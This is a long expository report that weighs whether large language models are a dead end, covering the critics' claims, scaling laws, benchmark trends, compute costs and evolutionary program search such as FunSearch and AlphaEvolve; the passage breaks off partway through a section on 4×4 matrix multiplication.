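# Whether large language models are a dead end

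## What "dead end" means and how language-model systems are built

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They write software and answer questions, and in 2026 they proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

Several of the most decorated people in the field think that large language models will not lead to machines with human-level general ability. One is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a Turing Award winner. NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) reproduces a January 2026 New York Times headline in which he warns that the industry is heading toward a "dead end". The phrase has become a common name for the whole dispute, but it covers at least four different claims, and telling them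 apart takes some knowledge of how these systems work.

### How a language model is made and used

Developers begin training by splitting a large amount of text into tokens (words or fragments of words). At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, so that the penalty would be slightly smaller next time. A network predicts the next line of a proof or a program better if it has picked up something about proofs and programs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that this stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting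 base model has broad knowledge but does not yet work well as an assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an evaluator, a program that scores or accepts a proposed answer without human judgement, for instance by running code against tests. Bengio and colleagues found that since early 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation during use, and less from size alone.

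When someone asks a trained model a question, the software around it draws one token at random according to the network's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The same question can therefore get a different answer each time. The weights don't change during this process, so the model can use what it picks up in a conversation only while that text remains in its input.

A model's answer can depend heavily on how much text it writes first. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that answered immediately gave a sugar cube, while one that first wrote out a chain of thought, the intermediate text before an answer, checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and settled on the coffee bean. The computation used to produce an answer is called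 inference compute, and writing a longer chain of thought is one way to use more of it.

Developers then put software around the model. They may let it call tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, give it a memory, pass its answers to an evaluator, or run it in a loop where it plans, acts, reads the result and plans again. The last arrangement is usually called an agent. ChatGPT is a system rather than a model like GPT-5, because it combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

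### Four claims under one phrase

People who call LLMs a dead end may be asserting any of the following:

- Claim A: LLMs cannot produce anything new.
- Claim B: the present recipe is about to stop improving.
- Claim C: the recipe cannot reach human-level general ability without a different architecture.
- Claim D: the system that eventually gets there will contain nothing of importance from LLMs.

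If A were true, it would settle C, since human-level ability includes finding new things, but refuting A would not refute C. B could hold for some years and C still be false, if somebody then found the missing improvement. C also does not imply D, just as a car needs more than an engine but still has one.

LeCun asserts C without qualification. In an April 2026 lecture, he called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He wants to build on world models, which predict how an environment changes after an action. He also comes close to asserting A. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026), he defines intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training and denies that LLMs have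 it, though he grants that AI systems can write code and win mathematical olympiads.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and also a Turing Award winner, asserts C and comes closest of the three to D. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that LLMs start in the wrong place and rejected the idea that they offer a good basis for later learning from experience. He has since sounded warmer. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls LLMs "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and skilled language perhaps a quarter of intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the strictest form of D.

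Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, asserts B and C. In July 2024 he wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI "will soon flame out", and he later told Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, that LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns". He does not assert D, because the hybrids he recommends in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* still use neural networks for pattern recognition, with classical symbolic programs for planning and reasoning.

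LeCun and Sutton both have companies built on the alternatives they recommend, and LeCun's has raised over a billion dollars. The laboratories that sell LLMs have far more money at stake on the other side, so financial interest doesn't help much in deciding whom to believe.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

Suppose a model writes a thousand attempted proofs, a proof checker rejects 999 of them, and the remaining one settles an open problem. Did the LLM settle the problem, or did the system that combines it with the checker?

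Marcus argues in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is "neurosymbolic" rather than a pure LLM. His main evidence is that its leaked source code contains a 3,167-line component full of hand-written if-then rules. He puts AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, in the same class. The programmer who blogs as antirez emphasizes the opposite case, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which has the basic structure of an ordinary LLM. Antirez also points to other work that needed only about 1,000 examples to draw complex reasoning out of a model, and takes this as a hint that the model had already learned what it needed to reason during pre-training.

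Both can be right, since they are describing different objects, but whether a claim is true can depend on which object is meant. François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of adaptation to unfamiliar puzzles, says in *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* that LLMs cannot adapt to novelty, but adds that this holds only until someone uses them in a search loop or something similar. On that view, claim A is true of the network alone but false of the network plus a loop. Outsiders can't always tell which of the two they are looking at. When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that nobody outside knew whether the model had written each proof in one go or had worked back and forth with Lean, a programming language and proof checker that verifies every step.

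In this report, "LLM" means the network, including any chain of thought it writes. "LLM-based system" means one or more such networks together with the software around them (search loops, tools, memory and evaluators). R1 is therefore an LLM, while Claude Code is an LLM-based system, as is any model with search and a proof checker attached. Without this distinction, a sceptic can credit every success to the surrounding software and blame every failure on the network, and an enthusiast can credit the network with work that the checker did.

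In claim C, a "different architecture" means one whose main learned component is something other than an LLM, so adding a proof checker to an LLM doesn't qualify. Marcus could fairly object that adding symbolic parts is the change he has long asked for. But if that counts, C is no longer a prediction that the laboratories' current approach will fail, because they already add symbolic parts.

### Untapped capacity and pass@k

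Untapped capacity is the difference between what a fixed model does when asked once and what it can do with better use, such as search, tools or more time. One simple measure of it is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

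If a model solves a problem on average once in 1,000 tries, anyone who looks at a single answer will probably conclude that it can't solve the problem. But 1,000 independent samples have about a 63% chance of containing at least one correct answer, since 0.999^1000 is about 0.37. The chance is about 10% with 100 samples and about 95% with 3,000.

That helps only if an evaluator can find the success. Someone who picks at random among the thousand answers is right one time in a thousand, exactly as before, and a slightly careless evaluator is nearly as bad. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, worked out the ceiling. Let the evaluator accept a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and let the system submit a random choice among the accepted answers. However many samples it draws, its chance of being right cannot exceed

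τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

When p is one in a thousand, an evaluator that accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones caps success at about 9%. If it accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers, the cap is still only 50%. So when correct answers are rare, the evaluator has to be nearly perfect. Proof checkers come close, and good test suites sometimes do. Checkable tasks are those whose answers an evaluator can judge easily and reliably, and much of the argument about LLMs depends on how far success on these tasks carries over to others.

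*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts with and without an evaluator. In the first test, a model made 250 attempts to fix each of a set of real software bugs, with the projects' own tests as evaluator. The share of bugs with at least one working fix rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. In the second test, a small model attempted competition mathematics problems without an evaluator. Increasing the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share for which the best selection method, whether majority vote or a learned scoring model, chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

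More recent work shows the same gap. On 441 hard geometry problems, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports 24% for a single attempt, 69% for pass@16 (at least one of 16 attempts is correct) and only 38% when a trained selector chose the answer. Some of that 69% may be lucky guesses, since it counts correct final answers regardless of the reasoning.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) defines pass@k for a set of problems as the average of the formula's results for each problem. Putting the average p into the formula instead gives too high a figure. In Iyengar's example, a model solves competition problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would be expected to solve 96% of them within ten tries. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

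A high pass@k means little when k is enormous. Brown and colleagues point out that, with unlimited samples, any model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually produce every correct answer. With a practical number of samples, the capacity may be missing. In the same experiments, one family of older models solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each one.

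### What would count for or against each claim

A is the easiest claim to test, because one clear counterexample refutes it. It would gain support if apparent discoveries kept turning out to be in the training data or to be the work of a human collaborator. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted that the question would stay unsettled for a long time, because "novel" and "useful" can be interpreted in many ways. Less than a year later, the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced, in a note that Willison (2026) quotes, that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for weeks. By August, Gowers (2026) was discussing, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, ten major problems that OpenAI had solved, including one of the most important in group theory. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's models, proved the Riemann hypothesis,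 a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mocks a 2021 label for programs that merely recombine their training text.

Claim A is false as stated, at least for LLM-based systems. A narrower version, about new concepts that people can adopt and build on, has not been refuted. Marcus (2026) objects in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the proof has so far yielded no such concepts.

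Evidence can count against B only if B includes a date and a definition of the recipe. Flat results despite rising spending on pre-training, post-training and inference compute would establish B, but a stall in pre-training alone would not if the other two kept producing gains. Earlier announcements have not held up so far. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling* records Chollet saying in 2024 that existing methods had reached a plateau, and Marcus's "soon" dates from the same summer. The next such forecast could still be right, and Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown or plateau by 2030 plausible, along with steady progress and acceleration.

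C is a claim that something cannot happen, so only building the thing would refute it outright. Short of that, the best evidence concerns weaknesses that critics named in advance, such as difficulty learning on the job or handling the physical world. C becomes more plausible if these persist through several generations of better models and less plausible if they shrink. Results in mathematics are weaker evidence than the headlines suggest, because Sutton had already described mathematics, in Patel's interview, as closer to computation than to learning about the world. Chollet made a similar distinction in January 2025, in a remark that Willison reposted, when he said that passing his puzzle test shows something beyond memorised skill but is little evidence of how close a system is to human intelligence. People could also disagree about what would count as a remedy. One contributor to *On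 Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Richard Sutton* notes that continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after a system goes into use, could be a property of the whole system even if the LLM inside it never changes.

The best available test of D is to compare agents that learn from experience starting from an LLM with agents that learn from experience starting from nothing. If the agents that start from an LLM do better, that would be evidence against D. It would support D if a system that never trained on human text overtook LLM-based systems across a broad range of tasks. Sutton's own company may not provide a clean test. His co-founder Khurram Javed told Sequoia Capital that their methods could not simply take over an existing model but could be used to train a new foundation model from scratch, and such a model might still owe a good deal to LLMs.

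## Whether bigger models and more data still pay off

For about five years from 2020, laboratories improved LLMs mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text. Claim B, that the present recipe is about to stop improving, began as the claim that this approach no longer worked. It still works, as far as outsiders can tell. But each further gain costs far more than the last, and other methods have probably produced more than half of the progress since late 2024.

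### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The loss is the average of the penalty −log p over many tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

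L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the part of the loss that comes from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the part that comes from training on too little text. A and B set how large those parts are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what another person will write next.

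Hoffmann's team published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit even worse. The original constants imply that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team used for its own model, Chinchilla.

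The best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the compute budget. Training compute C, the total number of arithmetic operations, is roughly 6ND. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the ratio that minimises L for a fixed C, and finds that it grows as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). Since α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero, so a developer with more compute should increase model size and training text in roughly the same proportion.

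Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table applies the corrected constants to that model and to versions with ten and a hundred times as many parameters and tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
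| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |
| unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1.817 |

Making a model ten times larger and training it on ten times as much text takes a hundred times the compute. This shrinks each of the two removable parts of the loss by a little more than half and lowers the total by 0.088, or about 4%. The loss is then only 0.069 above its floor, so no amount of further scaling could lower it by another 0.088. The next hundredfold increase in compute lowers it by only 0.039.

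If model size and training text grow in the best proportion, the removable loss shrinks with compute C as C^−0.178, where 0.178 is αβ/(α+β). Each halving of that loss takes about 49 times as much compute. The corrected constants also leave less room for improvement than people had thought. Chinchilla's removable loss was about 0.16 with the corrected constants, compared with 0.23 with the original ones.

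These figures are better for describing the shape of the curve than for predicting how a particular model will perform. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller training runs and found that it predicted larger ones poorly, and that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. The constants also apply only to one training method and one body of text, so a better method or cleaner text would change them.

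The loss also doesn't measure what people want from a model. A fall of 0.088 raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token only from 13.9% to 15.2%, but over a passage of 1,000 tokens it multiplies the probability of the whole passage by about 10^38. You can't tell from either number whether the model can now find a bug it used to miss. Most tokens in a proof are routine, so a model could get much better at the few that require an idea while its average loss barely changed. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) acknowledges that loss can be an imperfect proxy and notes that Hoffmann's team also checked its conclusions on practical tasks.

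### Why people expected a plateau

Diminishing returns in the loss were one reason. Another was that people have written a limited amount of text. If the supply had run out at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.892 by the formula, slightly worse than that of a model with ten times Chinchilla's size and ten times its text.

The real supply of text is much larger. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI* reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates it at 300 trillion high-quality tokens, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, one pass through all of it would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, using about 46,000 times Chinchilla's training compute. By that calculation, text is not yet the tightest limit on scaling.

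The estimate is generous, though, because no developer is likely to have the whole stock of text, and developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models on much more text than the ratio implies because small models are cheaper to run. That uses up text faster than following the ratio would.

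In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. Many users were disappointed because it was expensive and did not seem clearly better than smaller models trained to reason at length. People who already expected a plateau saw this as confirmation.

In November of that year Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, made the best-known version of the argument. According to The Decoder (2025), he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling" and that the field was returning to an age of research, in which models would have to learn more efficiently, as people do. After many readers took this as a prediction that progress would stop, he clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. His position is therefore much closer to claim C than to claim B, and rising scores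 don't refute it.

### What the scores did next

To see whether progress slowed, someone has to compare models over several years, and single benchmarks are bad at this. A test that was hard in 2023 is useless once every model scores 95%. The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to get round the problem. Epoch AI gathers results from many benchmarks and assumes that a model's expected score on each one follows an S-shaped curve,

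score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d))),

where c is the capability of the model, d the difficulty of the benchmark and s how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. A program then finds the values of c, d and s that best fit all the results at once. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, it can place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if they share no useful benchmark. Each model needs results on at least four.

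The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Measured this way, progress sped up. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models and those without long reasoning. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Extrapolating the September trend gave about 168 for that week,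 with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so the new score was at the top of the range. These results are hard to reconcile with claim B if it means that progress would plateau in 2025 or 2026.

In Epoch's data, GPT-4.5 scored 138, compared with 126 for GPT-4 two years earlier. That was about two points above the trend line for models of its kind, though the line includes GPT-4.5 itself, which pulls it slightly toward that score. The bigger model had therefore improved about as much as past experience suggested it would. It disappointed because o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier, had already scored 143.

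Meta's Llama 3.1 models, released together in July 2024, allow a cleaner comparison of size. The version with 8 billion parameters scored 115, the one with 70 billion 125, and the one with 405 billion 129. Going from 8 to 70 billion added ten points, but the further sixfold increase added only between three and four, and the two larger models' 90% ranges overlap. Text and training methods could also make up for smaller size. The 8-billion-parameter model, trained on far more text than its predecessors, scored slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from the year before.

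### How much of this came from size and text

The speed-up began just as laboratories changed several things at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lists heavier use of reinforcement learning in post-training, more inference compute and chains of thought. It found acceleration on three of four measures. On all three, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. There was a one-off jump between the lines, and the one for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. This pattern suggests that the new methods together contributed to the speed-up, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed or how much came from larger models.

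Comparing models built on the same base better separates the effect of training methods from that of size. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training the base of its DeepSeek-V3 model in a different way. V3 scored 133 on Epoch's index in December 2024, and R1 scored 140 a month later. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of the same 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The one that reasons at length scored 145, and the other scored 139. In both cases the 90% ranges don't overlap. The new methods added five to seven points with no increase in size, about as much as the whole field had been gaining in a year.

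If everything that drove progress before September 2024 had continued to add 6 points a year, the new methods would account for the other 8 of the 14. This estimate is crude because the old 6 points already included some post-training, and the contributions may not add up, since reinforcement learning probably works better on a stronger base model. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on the latest models because the leading laboratories no longer publish model sizes.

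The faster rate may not last. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, suggests that laboratories are scaling up methods that cost more to scale than pre-training, and that the early gains were cheap because spending on these methods started very low. If so, the rate should fall back as that spending catches up. This is a reasonable worry, and the scaling law shows a similar slowdown in pre-training. Two years on, however, the scores show no sign of one. Fable 5.2 scored above the trend, although Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is one data point.

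A more serious problem is what the index measures. Epoch AI itself warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make some models look more capable than they are, and suspects that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. The measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where an evaluator can check answers and RLVR is easiest to apply. Scores on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, have instead followed a single straight line. Epoch thinks this may be because laboratories haven't trained for such conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier results to compare with.

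The scale ranks models much more reliably than it measures the gaps between them. Treating the step from 160 to 170 as equal to the step from 130 to 140 assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, and nobody can check that assumption independently. The conclusion that models are still improving is therefore firmer than the conclusion that they are improving twice as fast.

Epoch also tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. So at least some of what a job requires is either not measured by the benchmarks or still too hard for the best models. A model can get a record score and still have large gaps, as one would expect from Sutskever's clarified view.

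### The falling price of a given score

While the best scores rose, the cost of matching older scores fell sharply. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

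The rate varies by subject. It was 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. It also slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score to about 5-fold two years later. Other estimates vary widely. An earlier one by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold, and mentions a study that found 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. The 13-fold figure is best read as a middling estimate of a very fast decline.

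Better models account for only part of the fall in price. Chips also improve, and companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Nils Lehr, commenting under Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies cover their losses with investors' money, so this subsidy may explain some of the fall.

Falling prices also don't show that the best models are getting better, since televisions got cheaper for decades while doing much the same thing. They bear on claim B only indirectly. The scaling law describes how much a model improves with more compute when the method stays fixed, but laboratories keep changing the method. A laboratory that learns to get the same result with a tenth of the compute benefits as if it had ten times as many chips, and it can use the freed compute for a larger model, more post-training or longer chains of thought. This is one reason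 progress has followed a fairly straight line even though the scaling law predicts steeply diminishing returns.

### How long the spending can grow

The straight-line trend in scores has also depended on a rapid increase in computing power. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* treats more compute for training and inference as the main driver of progress, with new algorithms and data as other important factors. If that is right, limits on chips, electricity and money would eventually slow the rise in scores.

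Growth in compute has slowed from its peak. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs of this aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI measured. At that rate, if the largest training runs kept using the same share of capacity, the 49-fold increase that halves the removable loss would take about four years.

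Spending is growing even faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. It estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Much of the money goes to serving customers rather than training models, so revenue can cover part of it. Even so, two more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's spending to around $640 billion a year.

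Buildings and power take longer to arrange than money. A one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and developers also need a site for it. In the November 2026 US elections, voters passed about 38 of 44 proposed limits on data centers, according to unofficial returns in Linford (2026), *AI data center limits pass as voters reshape the buildout*. Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect 45% of the capacity planned in the United States. Companies can build elsewhere, and a temporary ban may only delay a project, but growth of three- or fourfold a year leaves little room for delays.

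Growth in compute will therefore probably slow within a few years. Whether scores also improve more slowly depends on how much more the laboratories can get from each unit of compute. Most recent gains in that efficiency have come from methods applied after pre-training.

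## Evolutionary search over programs: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A laboratory can also get more out of an LLM without further training. In an evolutionary coding agent, the model repeatedly rewrites a program while an evaluator scores each version, and the scores determine which versions the model builds on. Google DeepMind built the two best-known agents of this kind, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. Both improved on mathematical records using models with no special training for the problems.

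### FunSearch and the cap set problem

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch and tried it on the cap set problem. A cap set is a set of strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three strings add up to zero in every position, modulo 3 (so 3 and 6 count as 0). The aim is to find the largest cap set for a given n. Mathematicians know its size only up to n = 6. For n = 8 there are 6,561 strings, and far too many possible sets to try them all.

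In FunSearch, the model writes only a function that assigns a priority to each string, not the set itself. The researchers wrote a short fixed program, which they call a skeleton, that uses these priorities to build the set one string at a time. At each step, it adds the highest-priority string that would not complete a forbidden triple.

Suppose n = 2, every string has the same priority, and the skeleton breaks ties in counting order. It adds 00 and 01, then rejects 02 because the second digits of 00, 01 and 02 add up to 3, which counts as 0. Next it adds 10 and 11. Each of the remaining strings (12, 20, 21 and 22) would complete a triple, so it stops with a set of four, the largest possible.

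For larger n, the same rule picks exactly the strings that contain no 2, which gives a set of 2^n strings. That is 8 strings for n = 3, where the best possible is 9, and 256 for n = 8. To build a larger set, the skeleton has to consider the strings in a different order. The evaluator runs the skeleton and counts the strings in the finished set, so it can give a high score to a good priority function even if nobody understands why that function works.

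For n = 8, the previous record was 496. FunSearch produced a function that gives 512, though only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. The researchers then simplified the function by hand into an explicit description of the set.

The researchers learned more from the code when they studied how fast cap sets grow. Mathematicians want to know the upper limit of c_n^(1/n), where c_n is the size of the largest cap set for n digits. An early program raised the best lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read it, they noticed it treated the digits in a highly symmetric way. They restricted the search to sets with that symmetry and reached 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years. The best upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap remains.

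FunSearch also found a rule for bin packing, where a program must put each item into a bin as soon as it arrives and use as few bins as possible. On simulated batches of 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% more for the usual "best fit" rule.

### How the search runs

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve share the same basic loop:

```
programs = [starting program and its score]
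repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, others = choose(programs)
    prompt = task + others with their scores + parent
    edit   = model(prompt)
    child  = apply(edit, parent)
    score  = evaluate(child)
    if child ran and gave a valid result:
        add child and score to programs
return the program with the highest score
```

The starting program has to run, but it can be trivial. For cap sets it was a function that always returned the same number. FunSearch's prompt contains two earlier functions, with the lower-scoring one labelled version 0 and the higher-scoring one version 1, followed by a header for version 2 with no body. Since an LLM continues text, the natural continuation is a function that improves on both.

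The choice of parents matters because a search that always builds on its best program can get stuck. Every small change to that program may make it worse, while a weaker program of a different design could still be improved until it surpasses it. FunSearch therefore keeps several populations, called islands. Each prompt uses programs from a single island, and the new program is added to that island. Every four hours, the system deletes the programs on the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

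Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every test input. It chooses group i with probability

P_i = e^(s_i/T) / Σ_j e^(s_j/T),

where s_i is the group's score and T is a setting called the temperature. A group that scores T points more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to supply a parent. If T falls by half, it becomes about 7.4 times as likely. The system lowers T gradually as an island fills up and then returns it to its starting value, so periods of concentrating on the best programs alternate with periods of giving weaker ones a chance. Within a group, it favours shorter programs.

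In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) say that islands and another method, MAP-Elites, inspired their database of programs. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by features other than their score and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives length and code complexity as examples of such features. A 20-line program that scores 85 can survive alongside a 200-line program that scores 90 because they are in different cells. The shorter program may be easier to improve.

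### What AlphaEvolve added

FunSearch evolved one Python function of up to 20 lines, needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, and used about a million samples from the language model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file, and it can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single program, spread over many machines. It can run each new program on easy tests first and run harder tests only on the promising ones.

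The prompts are also richer and can contain instructions, equations and research papers, along with earlier programs and their results. The model replies with edits, each specifying a passage of code and its replacement. Novikov and colleagues used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash for many proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of samples, while FunSearch had used about a million. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who was sceptical of much else about the system, called this "a remarkable and unexpected improvement" in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025).

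For many mathematical problems, the evolving program is itself a search method. It receives the best object found so far and a time limit, for instance 1,000 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds in that time. One slow, compute-heavy call to the model can thus produce a program that tries millions of candidates with little computation for each. Programs that make large gains from a random start tend to score best early in a run, and later ones specialise in small refinements.

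The team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the matched results may already be the best possible, in which case AlphaEvolve could not have improved on them. Some of the improvements were small, such as lowering the bound in a Paul Erdős problem about overlapping sets from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Others were larger, such as a packing of hexagons that reduced the side of the outer hexagon from 4.000 to 3.942.

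The kissing number problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. Davis pointed out that the upper bound was 868, and found the result less interesting mathematically than the study of symmetry that had produced one of the earlier 592-sphere arrangements. That is a fair objection if the aim is to understand the problem, but the 593-sphere arrangement is still a new discovery.

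### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most widely reported result was an algorithm that multiplies two 4×4 matrices (square grids) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. Novikov and colleagues presented AlphaEvolve's algorithm as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years.

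An algorithm of this type forms 48 products. Each product is a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix times a weighted sum of entries from the second. Each of the 16 entries of the answer is then a weighted sum of these products. Finding such an algorithm means choosing 48 × (16 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 weights that satisfy 4,096 equations exactly.

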